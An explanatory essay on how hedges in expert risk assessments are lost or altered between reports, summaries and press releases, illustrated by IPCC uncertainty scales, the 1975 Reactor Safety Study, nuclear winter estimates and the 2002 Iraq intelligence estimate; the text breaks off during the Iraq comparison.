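# How hedged expert risk estimates become confident claims

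## What a hedge is and how one gets lost

Governments often appoint experts to judge the existing evidence on a disputed risk, such as a reactor accident, a warming climate or, lately, advanced artificial intelligence. Their report is called an assessment. The experts seldom know enough to answer with a plain yes or no, so they attach limits to their findings. Most people learn of the findings from a summary, a news story or a speech, which may leave out some of those limits.

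A hedge is any wording that limits a claim. The common kinds are these:

- a range: "between 2 and 10%";
- a condition: "if the owner makes no repairs" (a probability or date that holds only under such an assumption is a conditional estimate);
- a probability: "a one in ten chance";
- a confidence rating: "medium confidence";
- a stated dissent: "three of the twelve panel members disagreed";
- a cautious word: "may", "could", "suggests".

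The doubts behind these wordings differ in kind. The 2001 *Working Group II* report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lists sources of doubt including missing data, badly structured models, vaguely defined terms and the difficulty of predicting human behaviour.

### The usual path of a finding

A finding starts in a study. Assessment authors weigh that study against others and write their judgement in a chapter, which opens with an executive summary. A policymakers' summary, the short document at the front of the assessment, draws on all the chapters. A press office turns the policymakers' summary into a release, and campaigners, companies and officials cite one of these two documents, rarely the chapter.

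Shortening a report to fit a page limit can remove a finding's hedges before anyone with a stake has asked for a change. The IPCC (2018) defines its policymakers' summary as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and government delegates approve the text line by line. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, a comparison of successive summaries for the climate news site Carbon Brief, put the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment at over 3,000 pages and its policymakers' summary at around 40. Piers Forster, a climate scientist who helped to draft that summary, told McSweeney that the drafters left out many numbers to keep it short and so "had to integrate findings".

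Some hedges are never written down. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) warned in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it. They suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion, because otherwise the agreed range may be too narrow.

### One invented estimate, followed to the end

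Suppose that twelve engineers assess an ageing dam. Their chapter reads: "If the owner makes no repairs, the dam has a 2 to 10% chance of failing within 30 years (medium confidence)." Nine of the twelve accept the range and three think it too high. They also report that the east wall is cracking (high confidence) and that a failure would flood the town (low confidence). The evidence about the dam stays the same throughout this example.

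The executive summary has room for two findings, so its drafters keep the one about the cracks and the failure estimate and leave out the less certain one about the town. This is selection, the choice of which findings enter a summary. The summary's claims are firmer as a group than the chapter's, even though the drafters have reworded nothing.

To save a line, they then put both findings under the high confidence rating that had applied only to the cracks: "The east wall is cracking and, without repairs, the dam has a 2 to 10% chance of failing within 30 years (high confidence)."

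Whoever drafts the policymakers' summary drops the condition that the dam goes unrepaired, perhaps because nobody has yet voted money for repairs and it seems too obvious to mention. The forecast then appears to apply even if the dam is repaired. The press officer deletes the low end of the range and the rating, which leaves "a 10% chance of failing", and adds that "three in four dam engineers" stand behind the figure, extending a count of nine out of twelve panel members to the whole profession.

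The water ministry lowers the reservoir as a precaution while it decides on repairs, because it cannot rule out a dam failure. A campaigner treats this precaution as a finding by writing that the ministry "has found the dam unsafe".

The dam's owner can use the same chapter to support the opposite claim. The owner gets "Experts give the dam a 98% chance of standing" by subtracting the low end of the range from a hundred and leaving out everything else. Both the campaigner and the owner can cite the chapter, but neither has accurately reported what it says.

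The estimate drifted. Drift is a change in the certainty expressed for a claim, from one text to a later one, that new evidence does not explain. It can raise or lower that certainty. The campaigner and the owner also exert advocacy pressure, which is influence on wording from anyone who wants a particular decision, whether a sponsor, government, company, campaigner or the experts themselves. This pressure can push towards alarm or reassurance, but one cannot tell from its direction whether hedges will be added or removed. Removing a hedge from a warning alarms people, while removing one from an assurance or adding one to a warning calms them.

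Governments pushed in both directions at the 2021 session where they approved the IPCC's physical-science summary. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, follows the delegates' interventions. Saudi Arabia's delegation repeatedly asked for official uncertainty terms and numbers, which the chapter treats partly as a way of slowing the proceedings. Germany's delegation asked several times why the IPCC authors hedged statements they could make as plain fact. One such statement was that land will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors kept "virtually certain" because natural variability could hide the difference for a while. Since that hedge survived, evidence that delegates pressed for a more confident claim does not by itself show that the claim became more confident.

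### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC has done more than any other assessment body to standardise its hedges, which makes changes to them easier to trace. Its confidence terms grade how well the evidence and the agreement among experts support a finding, and its likelihood terms give the probability of an outcome. A gambler may put the chance of heads at 50% both for a coin he has tossed ten thousand times and for one he has never seen, but he has much more confidence in the first estimate.

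The scales took two decades to reach their present form. In 1990 the IPCC's physical-science group only sorted its findings under headings by how certain they were (Mastrandrea and Mach, 2011, *Treatment of uncertainties in IPCC Assessment Reports*). Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment, and tied five confidence terms to probabilities. The impacts group adopted this scale, but the physical-science group devised a separate one for likelihood, and the group on cutting emissions used neither. The IPCC (2005) responded by giving all authors both scales, each with numbers. In 2010 Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

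| Confidence term | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 95% or more | at least 9 in 10 | no number |
| High | 67–95% | about 8 in 10 | no number |
| Medium | 33–67% | about 5 in 10 | no number |
| Low | 5–33% | about 2 in 10 | no number |
| Very low | 5% or less | less than 1 in 10 | no number |

Likelihood kept its numbers:

| Likelihood term (2010) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
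| Extremely likely (occasional use) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability bands overlap on purpose. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so an editor who changes "very likely" to "likely" leaves the claim true but less precise.

Under the 2010 guidance, authors first rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement (low, medium or high). They then use both ratings to judge a level of confidence, without a formula. If the evidence supports a probability and confidence is high or very high, they may give the likelihood without stating the confidence. A "very likely" with no stated confidence therefore implies that the evidence behind it is good. When one finding depends on another, the guidance also calls for a separate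 rating of the conditional finding's certainty. Following that rule would have prevented the merger in the dam report. By the 2005 numbers, a high-confidence claim has about 8 chances in 10 of being right and a medium-confidence claim about 5. The merged sentence implied about 8 chances in 10 that both claims were right, but the chance cannot exceed about 5 in 10, and it is about 4 in 10 if the claims are independent.

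People confuse the two scales partly because the IPCC once defined them in similar terms. In 2005, "very high confidence" meant at least 9 chances in 10 of being correct, and "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. Mastrandrea and Mach found at least four ways of combining the terms in the 2007 fourth assessment. Some authors kept them apart, some used both in one sentence, and some used them interchangeably. Others adjusted the likelihood to reflect their confidence. In the chapter on the causes of warming, they lowered the likelihoods to allow for uncertainties that the statistics had missed, but they didn't specify by how much, so later readers could not recover the adjustment.

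The policymakers' summary on impacts in the same assessment called it "likely" that human-caused warming had discernibly affected many physical and biological systems. It then drew nearly the same conclusion, for the previous three decades, with "high confidence". In the IPCC's tables, "likely" means a chance above 66% and "high confidence" means a chance of about 80%. The chapter and the policymakers' summary also gave rising risks to coasts "very high confidence", and the technical summary, a longer digest for specialists, added that the risks were "very likely". Mastrandrea and Mach suspected that "very high confidence" and "very likely" did not express different kinds of doubt there. The drift looks like the result of untidy editing, and nothing suggests that an interested party caused it.

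The 2010 change followed a review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, which advised the IPCC not to attach subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), a purely qualitative scale would keep people from reading confidence as a probability. The habit has persisted since the numbers were removed. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked authors in the sixth assessment cycle what probability range they attached to "likely" and "very unlikely". Respondents gave wider ranges when the term appeared with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". That is a sensible reaction to thin evidence, but the official range for "likely" is the same in both cases. Only 346 people opened the survey and many skipped questions, so the result shows that some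 specialists blur the scales but is weak evidence of how many do.

In 2013 the IPCC judged it "very unlikely", a 0 to 10% chance, that the Atlantic's main system of warm and cold currents would collapse this century. In 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that there would be no abrupt collapse before 2100. A reader still using the 2005 table would take that to mean even odds. McSweeney explains that, under the IPCC's own rules, the new wording suggests the IPCC no longer thought its evidence was good enough to give a probability.

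### Telling drift from new evidence

That finding became less certain between reports, but the IPCC's best-known statement, about human influence on the climate, became more certain. In 1990 its summary said that humankind "is capable of" raising the global temperature. The 1995 summary said that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 most of the warming of the previous 50 years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, and in 2007 this became "very likely" for most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. The 2013 summary called it "extremely likely" that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century, and the 2021 summary called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

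The evidence grew throughout the 31 years in which the hedges fell away, which a comparison of the wordings alone would miss. Between the last two reports, the estimate of warming since 1850–1900 rose from 0.78°C to 1.09°C. Further warming accounted for 0.19°C of the rise, and better data and methods for about 0.1°C. The IPCC also raised its rating of a human contribution to surface melt in Greenland from "likely" to "very likely", which the climate scientist Ruth Mottram attributed to a better understanding of what drives the melt. Assessments are meant to strengthen their claims when the evidence improves, so changes of this kind are not drift.

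In the last step, the claim changed along with the hedge. Unlike "dominant cause", "has warmed" doesn't specify how much of the warming people caused. It is a less demanding claim, so it deserves more certainty even on the same evidence. The IPCC's 2005 guidance had told authors to "avoid trivializing statements just to increase their confidence". Governments also negotiated the wording. Luxembourg proposed "unequivocal", several governments backed it, and Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the physical-science group, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The 2010 guidance already allowed authors to drop the qualifier where the evidence is overwhelming. The evidence, the guidance and political support all favoured "unequivocal", so we can't tell from this episode which of them decided the wording.

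Changes in certainty are easier to interpret within a single assessment than across reports. The chapter, the summary and the press release all rest on the same evidence, so a change in certainty between them must have another cause. To compare separate reports, someone first has to establish that they make the same claim and then find out what researchers learned in the meantime.

There are four competing views about whether and why hedges go missing. One is that sponsors, companies and campaigners remove them because they gain from firm claims. Critics said this about the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American estimate of the risk of nuclear accidents. Another is that experts make their reports too cautious when they must agree on a common text under hostile scrutiny. A third is that most of the change comes from selection, because uncertain findings are left in the chapters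 while the sentences repeated elsewhere keep their wording. The last is that dropping a hedge is sometimes right, because a qualifier on a settled fact also misleads people.

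## The case that sponsors' interests strip hedges: the Reactor Safety Study

Sponsors are easiest to blame when they need a reassuring answer, pay for the assessment and publicise the result themselves. All three conditions held for the American government and the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about four million dollars. Congress abolished the AEC before they had finished, and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the report in October 1975.

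### What the AEC hoped to show

The AEC wanted to replace an older study that had become an embarrassment. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause seven billion dollars of damage. The AEC called such an accident extremely improbable but admitted that nobody knew how improbable. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces what followed. A 1965 update estimated worse consequences, perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish it. One contractor tried to estimate the probability from the few years of operating data, and could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A second attempt, which relied on judgement, put it between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion a year. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both estimates useless.

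By 1972 the AEC had lost an important environmental case in court, and members of Congress were talking about breaking it up. According to a colleague's notes, its general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought that a new study would "bury" the old one. The AEC's chairman told Congress that the study would inform the agency's advice on extending the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what companies must pay after a nuclear accident. This comes from a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the NRC, sent to Congress.

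James Ramey, one of the AEC's commissioners, saw both danger and opportunity in the project. He resisted any estimate of deaths until Rasmussen could show that accidents were improbable, and quipped that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of one human life. He also added a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars, aeroplanes and lifts, which Wellock writes became the executive summary. Ramey dropped his resistance in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million. In September, eleven months before his draft was ready, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

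### From failure rates to an accident probability

No American commercial reactor had melted its core, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability of an accident from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. They had to build it up from the failures of individual parts. General Electric had tried this in 1953 for the government's plutonium reactors. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400* that the attempt failed partly because the company's statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

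Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each path is a possible accident, and multiplying the probabilities along it gives the chance of that accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts whose failure rates are known. The analyst adds the probabilities of these smaller failures if any one of them would be enough, and multiplies them if all must happen together. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example, the safety systems lose power if either their alternating or their direct current fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is 2 in 1,000.

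In a hypothetical reactor, the main cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. Two emergency pumps back it up, and either can cool the core alone. Each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts once in 10 million years.

Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that stops both, such as a flooded room or a valve that a mechanic left shut. Each pump is as reliable as before, but both now fail together about 11 times in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts about once in 900,000 years. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode or common-cause failures. An analyst who misses them will make the reactor look about eleven times safer than it is.

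A large uncertainty in one input also widens the range of the final estimate. For most of the failure rates that Rasmussen's team used, the top of the range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. Suppose the invented pumps have a range of 100, so that each fails somewhere between once in 1,000 attempts and once in 10. Both pumps are the same model, so if the rate is wrong for one it is wrong for the other, and multiplying the two rates squares the error. The chance of a melted core then runs from one in a billion to one in 100,000 a year, a range of 10,000. If the analyst mistakenly let the two pumps' errors vary separately, high values for one would partly cancel low values for the other, and the range would shrink to about 700, making the estimate look more precise than it is.

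In the main report, Rasmussen's team called common-mode failures the study's "most uncertain area" and conceded that nobody can prove a fault tree complete. They nonetheless believed they had caught the shared causes of failure that mattered. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

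### The main report and its executive summary

In its written instructions of August 1972, the AEC accepted that the results would be "imprecise in some aspects" and told the team to report the range in its predictions.

In the executive summary, the team wrote that the results "suggest" that the risks to the public are "comparatively small". They wrote that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. A person living near a reactor, by their estimate, had one chance in five billion a year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 4,000 of dying in a road accident. They put the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, which "coincides with the probability that a meteor" would kill as many in an American town.

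The executive summary does contain hedges. Notes under the graphs allow for an error of a factor of five either way in the nuclear probabilities and a factor of four in the number of deaths. The summary also includes the core-melt figure, and the team declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable. But it omits several limits stated in the main report. It leaves out the fact that the team analysed only two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to 100. It also leaves out the fact that the figures exclude sabotage, because the team found no convincing way to estimate its probability. Nor does it discuss common-mode failures.

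The executive summary left the word "early" out of a table's title. In the main report, the table containing the one-in-five-billion figure is headed "Individual Risk of Early Fatality by Various Causes", but in the summary it is headed "Average Risk of Fatality by Various Causes". Early deaths are those that follow within about a year, and the team expected far more people to fall ill later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. According to a footnote, the summary's graphs cover only early deaths because nobody had comparable figures on the long-term effects of other accidents. The summary includes no such note later, when it gives the chance of people near a reactor "being killed".

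The NRC's press release went even further than the executive summary. According to the summary, other hazards were 10,000 times more likely than reactors to cause large numbers of deaths. According to the release, as quoted in Hendrie's statement, reactors were 10,000 times less likely to produce "fatal accidents" of any size. The summary's results "suggest" that the risks are "comparatively small", whereas the release's "overall conclusion" is that they are "very low". Since the release accompanied the report, its firmer wording is drift rather than a response to new evidence.

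The changes between the draft of August 1974 and the final text are less informative. The overall estimate hardly moved, from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 20,000. The team received about 90 letters of comment and published its replies and the resulting changes as an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). Reviewers later complained that the team had evaded some good objections and left others unanswered. That is a fault in how the team handled criticism, but neither it nor the two estimates can show whether the hedges weakened between versions.

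### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, objected to the study, particularly its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Some had supported the study and others had attacked it.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's team had estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents too high or too low. Some of the team's choices made accidents look too likely, such as adopting cautious assumptions from regulators and giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had at the Browns Ferry plant. Other choices, including an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, made accidents look too rare. The reviewers had no way of weighing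 these errors against each other. But they were certain that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step of the calculation to the next.

They still called the study a "conscientious and honest effort", judged its method sound and urged the NRC to use that method more widely. Frank von Hippel, one of the seven, dissented in a footnote. He doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts are much rarer than experience alone can establish. When Rasmussen's team wrote, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. The chance of that happening would be 99% if the true rate were one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and still 67% if it were one per 500. The record was therefore only weak evidence for the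 lower rate, and most of the confidence in that rate had to come from the fault trees.

The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than the rest. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report". They said it failed to convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty about its probability, and so lent itself to misuse. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the report as a summary.

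At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978), officials reported that a search of old correspondence had found the NRC describing the executive summary as a "fair and accurate explanation" of the study for laymen. When one official remarked that the Lewis review had "a different tone", Commissioner John Ahearne objected that the difference was not one of tone, since Lewis had said the document was not a summary at all. The official also admitted that the staff could not agree on what the reviewers had found, and that people seemed to read their own opinions into the review.

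In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and declared the study's overall numerical estimate of accident risk unreliable. It kept the study's method and component parts. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

The NRC also restored some hedges. According to the instructions Hendrie sent to Congress, it would distribute the executive summary only with the Lewis review. Staff who compared nuclear risks with others had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates far below what experience has established. Von Hippel's footnote had made the second point.

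### Whether anyone pressed on the wording

The study's critics suspected that the AEC had got the answer it wanted. Henry Kendall, a physicist who helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast within days of the withdrawal, that the AEC had badly needed a report that called reactors completely safe, "and that's what they got". But he would not call the slant deliberate. Udall, who had asked for the review, thought Rasmussen's work was conscientious and saw no blatant dishonesty.

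The record shows that the sponsor not only had a motive but also applied advocacy pressure. Ramey planned the comparisons before anyone had results to compare, and they became the part of the report that most people read. In the main report, the team maintained that the AEC had given it no direction beyond a general charter, but Wellock describes Ramey micromanaging parts of the study and its staffing. Ramey demonstrably influenced which material was selected. However, he left the AEC in 1973, two years before the final text, and Wellock does not report that he or anyone else asked the team to narrow a range or delete a caveat.

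The main result also went against the sponsor. AEC officials had expected the team to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event, but the team published a probability fifty times as high. The AEC would presumably have changed this result first if it had been able to dictate the findings.

The Lewis reviewers traced the overly narrow error bounds to the data and statistics in the body of the report, so the AEC's interests don't explain them either. A summary that copied the factor of five accurately would have passed on the same false precision without removing any hedges.

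People with nothing to gain also dropped conditions. Jim Lehrer, a journalist, opened the television discussion by telling viewers that the study had likened the chance of "a serious nuclear accident" to that of a meteor hitting a city. The comparison covered only accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. By the study's figures, a core melt at one of 100 reactors was 5,000 times more likely. On the same programme, however, John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, denied that the NRC had pulled back its endorsement at all.

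The press release is the best evidence for blaming sponsors. The NRC issued it in its own name, and the known changes all make nuclear power look safer. If shortening alone were responsible, some of the cuts should have made it look more dangerous. But the surviving quotations come from the statement in which the NRC corrected itself, and the people who wrote it had reason to pick the most embarrassing lines. Counting every change in the full release would be a fairer test.

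### Why a good central estimate is not enough

The study's reputation recovered quickly. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 involved a small leak and operators' mistakes, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as major sources of risk. Defenders of the study add that its numbers held up, because NUREG-1150, a later reassessment of American reactors, gave similar core-melt estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared that report more carefully than the original study. It published a first draft in 1987, changed the analysis substantially after outside criticism, and put a second draft through two peer reviews in 1989.

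Agreement between the two studies is some evidence that the first one's central estimate was reasonable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second study also relied on probabilistic modelling and could have missed the same things. The agreement also does not answer the main criticism, since the Lewis reviewers had never claimed that the central estimate was wrong. Asked on television whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, Lewis answered that it was not, but that they were "not as clear" about its safety as they had been.

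Science Applications, Inc., one of the contractors on WASH-1400, thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen's team had claimed, but it did not accept the team's margin of error. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the company argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. It also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

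The margin of error matters because it changes the risk that a government should plan for. If a reactor's yearly chance of a core melt is equally likely to be five times above or five times below one in 20,000, the two possibilities are one in 4,000 and one in 100,000, and their average is about one in 7,700. If the factor is 50 instead of five, the possibilities are one in 400 and one in a million, and the average rises to about one in 800. The middle estimate is one in 20,000 both times, but a country with 100 reactors should expect a core melt about every 77 years in the first case and about every eight years in the second. An assessor who reports the narrow range when the evidence supports only the wide one has understated the risk, even if the middle estimate is right.

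## The case that the wish to warn strips hedges: nuclear winter and Iraq's nuclear programme

The sponsor of the Reactor Safety Study wanted to reassure the public. People who want to warn the public also have a reason to drop hedges, because a danger that experts call merely possible is easy to ignore. In late 1983 five American scientists announced that smoke from a nuclear war could block out the sun and freeze much of the northern hemisphere. In October 2002 the American government published a warning about Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In each case, a more cautious text based on the same evidence survives from the same months.

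### The 1983 model

The idea of nuclear winter came from studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and measurements showed that the dusty air was warm and the ground beneath it unusually cold. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues worked out how much cooling a given amount of dust would cause, then checked the method against volcanic eruptions on Earth. They turned to nuclear war partly because the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out how much smoke burning cities and forests would produce. Sagan (1983) told this story in *Nuclear Winter*, an article in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers.

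*Nuclear Winter*, a scientific paper by Turco, Toon and colleagues, appeared in the journal Science in December 1983. The five scientists estimated, for each of several dozen imagined wars, how much smoke and dust would rise, how much sunlight the particles would absorb, how far the ground would cool and how long the particles would take to fall. Their baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of that used on cities and industry. In this case, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and most land stayed below freezing for months.

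The one-dimensional model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, in which particles could rise and fall but not drift sideways. Real winds would thin the cloud over the warring countries by carrying some of it elsewhere, and weather systems would bring part of it down sooner. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues explained that the calculations had also used annual average sunlight, which left out the seasons, and had treated land and ocean separately.

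The result depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would make, which the scientists had to assume. Sagan (1983) listed the assumptions in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in the policy journal Foreign Affairs. In the baseline war, fires burned 12,000 square kilometres of city centre and 230,000 of suburb. They consumed 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre in city centres, of which 1.1% became smoke, and 1.5 grams in suburbs, of which 3.6% became smoke. These assumptions give about 137 million tonnes of smoke, nine-tenths of it from the suburbs. Sagan put the threshold for severe cooling at about 100 million tonnes. If the true amount of smoke were a third lower, the baseline war would fall below that threshold, at least before counting the dust from explosions on the ground.

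The most surprising case was a war of only 100 megatons, in which 1,000 warheads set fire to the centres of 100 cities. The scientists assumed that 3.3% of the fuel became smoke, three times the share they had used for city centres in the baseline. At that rate, fires produce 100 million tonnes of smoke after burning about 3 billion tonnes of fuel, compared with about 9 billion at the baseline rate. But the scientists also made an assumption that made the predicted effects less severe. For a 3,000-megaton attack on missile silos, they assumed that nothing caught fire.

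### What Sagan wrote for each audience

In its abstract, *Nuclear winter*, the Science paper by Turco and four colleagues, said that smoke and dust "may" cause freezing temperatures on land. It called its results "necessarily imprecise", because a war could take many forms and the physics was uncertain, but judged the most probable effects "serious".

Sagan explained in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear winter model was one-dimensional and that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, so that temperatures would drop by, for example, 30°C instead of 40°C. He ignored this correction in the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also ignored an opposite effect, that the heated smoke might stay aloft much longer than the model allowed. He wrote that his calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications". Yet in the same article he claimed that the study "for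 the first time demonstrates" that severe and prolonged cold would follow a nuclear war.

He was similarly careful there about how small a war could cause a nuclear winter. He gave "an indication of a very rough threshold", at a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones on the ground. The first figure is below the 1,000 explosions in the 100-megaton war, the lowest in yield of the five wars in his table. In Parade he wrote that the threshold "is very low", which is vaguer than "a few hundred" but leaves out the words that marked the estimate as uncertain.

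Elsewhere in the Parade article, Sagan conceded that he and his colleagues might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder than they calculated. He wrote that winds would thin the cloud, but that in many cases this would not help enough. He did not tell Parade's readers that the model was one-dimensional or how large the correction might be. He also wrote that the land would stay below freezing for months "even for a summer war", although the model did not simulate summer.

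Sagan had helped to make the calculations, so he is very unlikely to have left out their limits because he misunderstood them. He also had a political reason to word the results strongly, since he urged the nuclear powers in Foreign Affairs to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time. But anyone writing for a Sunday magazine would probably have cut some technical caveats, starting with phrases such as "one-dimensional model". The loss of "very rough" is better evidence of a wish to warn, because those two plain words would have taken up almost no space.

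Disarmament campaigners valued the finding because it came from scientists. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quotes Randall Kehler, who coordinated a national campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, as saying that nobody could write the study off as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Brian Martin's essay *Nuclear winter* observed that those who emphasised the worst consequences presented themselves as scientists without political motives, though a few of them were drawing political conclusions. Sagan announced the findings at a public conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November. The first journal article followed only on 23 December, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) noted in a critical account of the publicity.

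Another strong version has no known campaigner behind it. In NASA's catalogue entry for the paper by Turco and colleagues, an unnamed writer stated that the "probable exchange" in a nuclear war would exceed 5,000 megatons. The scientists had assumed that figure for one imagined war. Sagan thought that a small war would be hard to contain, but he had written in both articles that nobody knew how much the two sides would fire. The catalogue's writer turned an assumption into a forecast, possibly just by summarising in a hurry.

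### How the estimate fared

In Foreign Affairs, Sagan reported that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had reached similar conclusions, citing a study not yet in print. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the academy, used more guarded language in 1985. According to a later volume from the National Academies, the council called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and believed that long-term climate effects with severe results for living things "could occur". It thought the outcome was about as likely to be worse than its baseline case as it was to be better. Other scientific bodies were firmer that year, including the Royal Society of Canada, which called nuclear winter a "formidable threat".

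In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in Foreign Affairs that three-dimensional models gave a milder result. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 very unlikely, though they still expected a large war to cause serious harm far from the fighting. Their less alarming account does not count as drift, because it came from better models. Schneider later co-wrote the IPCC's first common guidance on uncertainty.

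By 1990 Turco and colleagues called their 1983 numbers "first-order estimates". They said they had projected that land would cool by 10 to 25°C on average and by up to 30 to 35°C deep inside the continents. Sagan had used a larger drop, 40°C, as an example in Foreign Affairs. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and the US National Academies returned to the subject in a 2025 report.

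### Two versions of the Iraq estimate

The Iraq documents are intelligence assessments, which differ from scientific ones. The analysts were studying a government that hid things from them, and they could not publish their sources. The case is useful here because both the secret and the public wording survive.

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a subject. Senators asked for one on Iraq in September 2002, with a vote on war due the next month, and the agencies finished it within weeks. They also issued an unclassified "white paper", CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret estimate's main findings, CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), became public in July 2003. According to National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the government released them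 during a controversy over a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger.

| Subject | Secret estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Whether Iraq already had a bomb | "we assess that Saddam does not yet have nuclear weapons" | "Saddam probably does not yet have nuclear weapons" |
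| Earliest bomb without foreign uranium or plutonium | Probably not until "2007 to 2009" | Probably not until "the last half of the decade" |

On concealment, the analysts had described the limits of what they could see. The white paper's drafters presented these limits as a fact about Iraq and added the word "large". They also left out the analysts' admission that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programmes, and later wrote instead that such information "is yet to be uncovered", which implies that there was something to uncover.

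In the third pair, the public version adds a hedge. Adding "probably" to a reassuring statement makes it more alarming, but here it is defensible. Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces a list of confidence ratings from the end of the secret findings. The list gives only moderate confidence to the judgement that Iraq had no bomb, so "probably" reflected a real uncertainty that the public could not have seen from "does not" alone.

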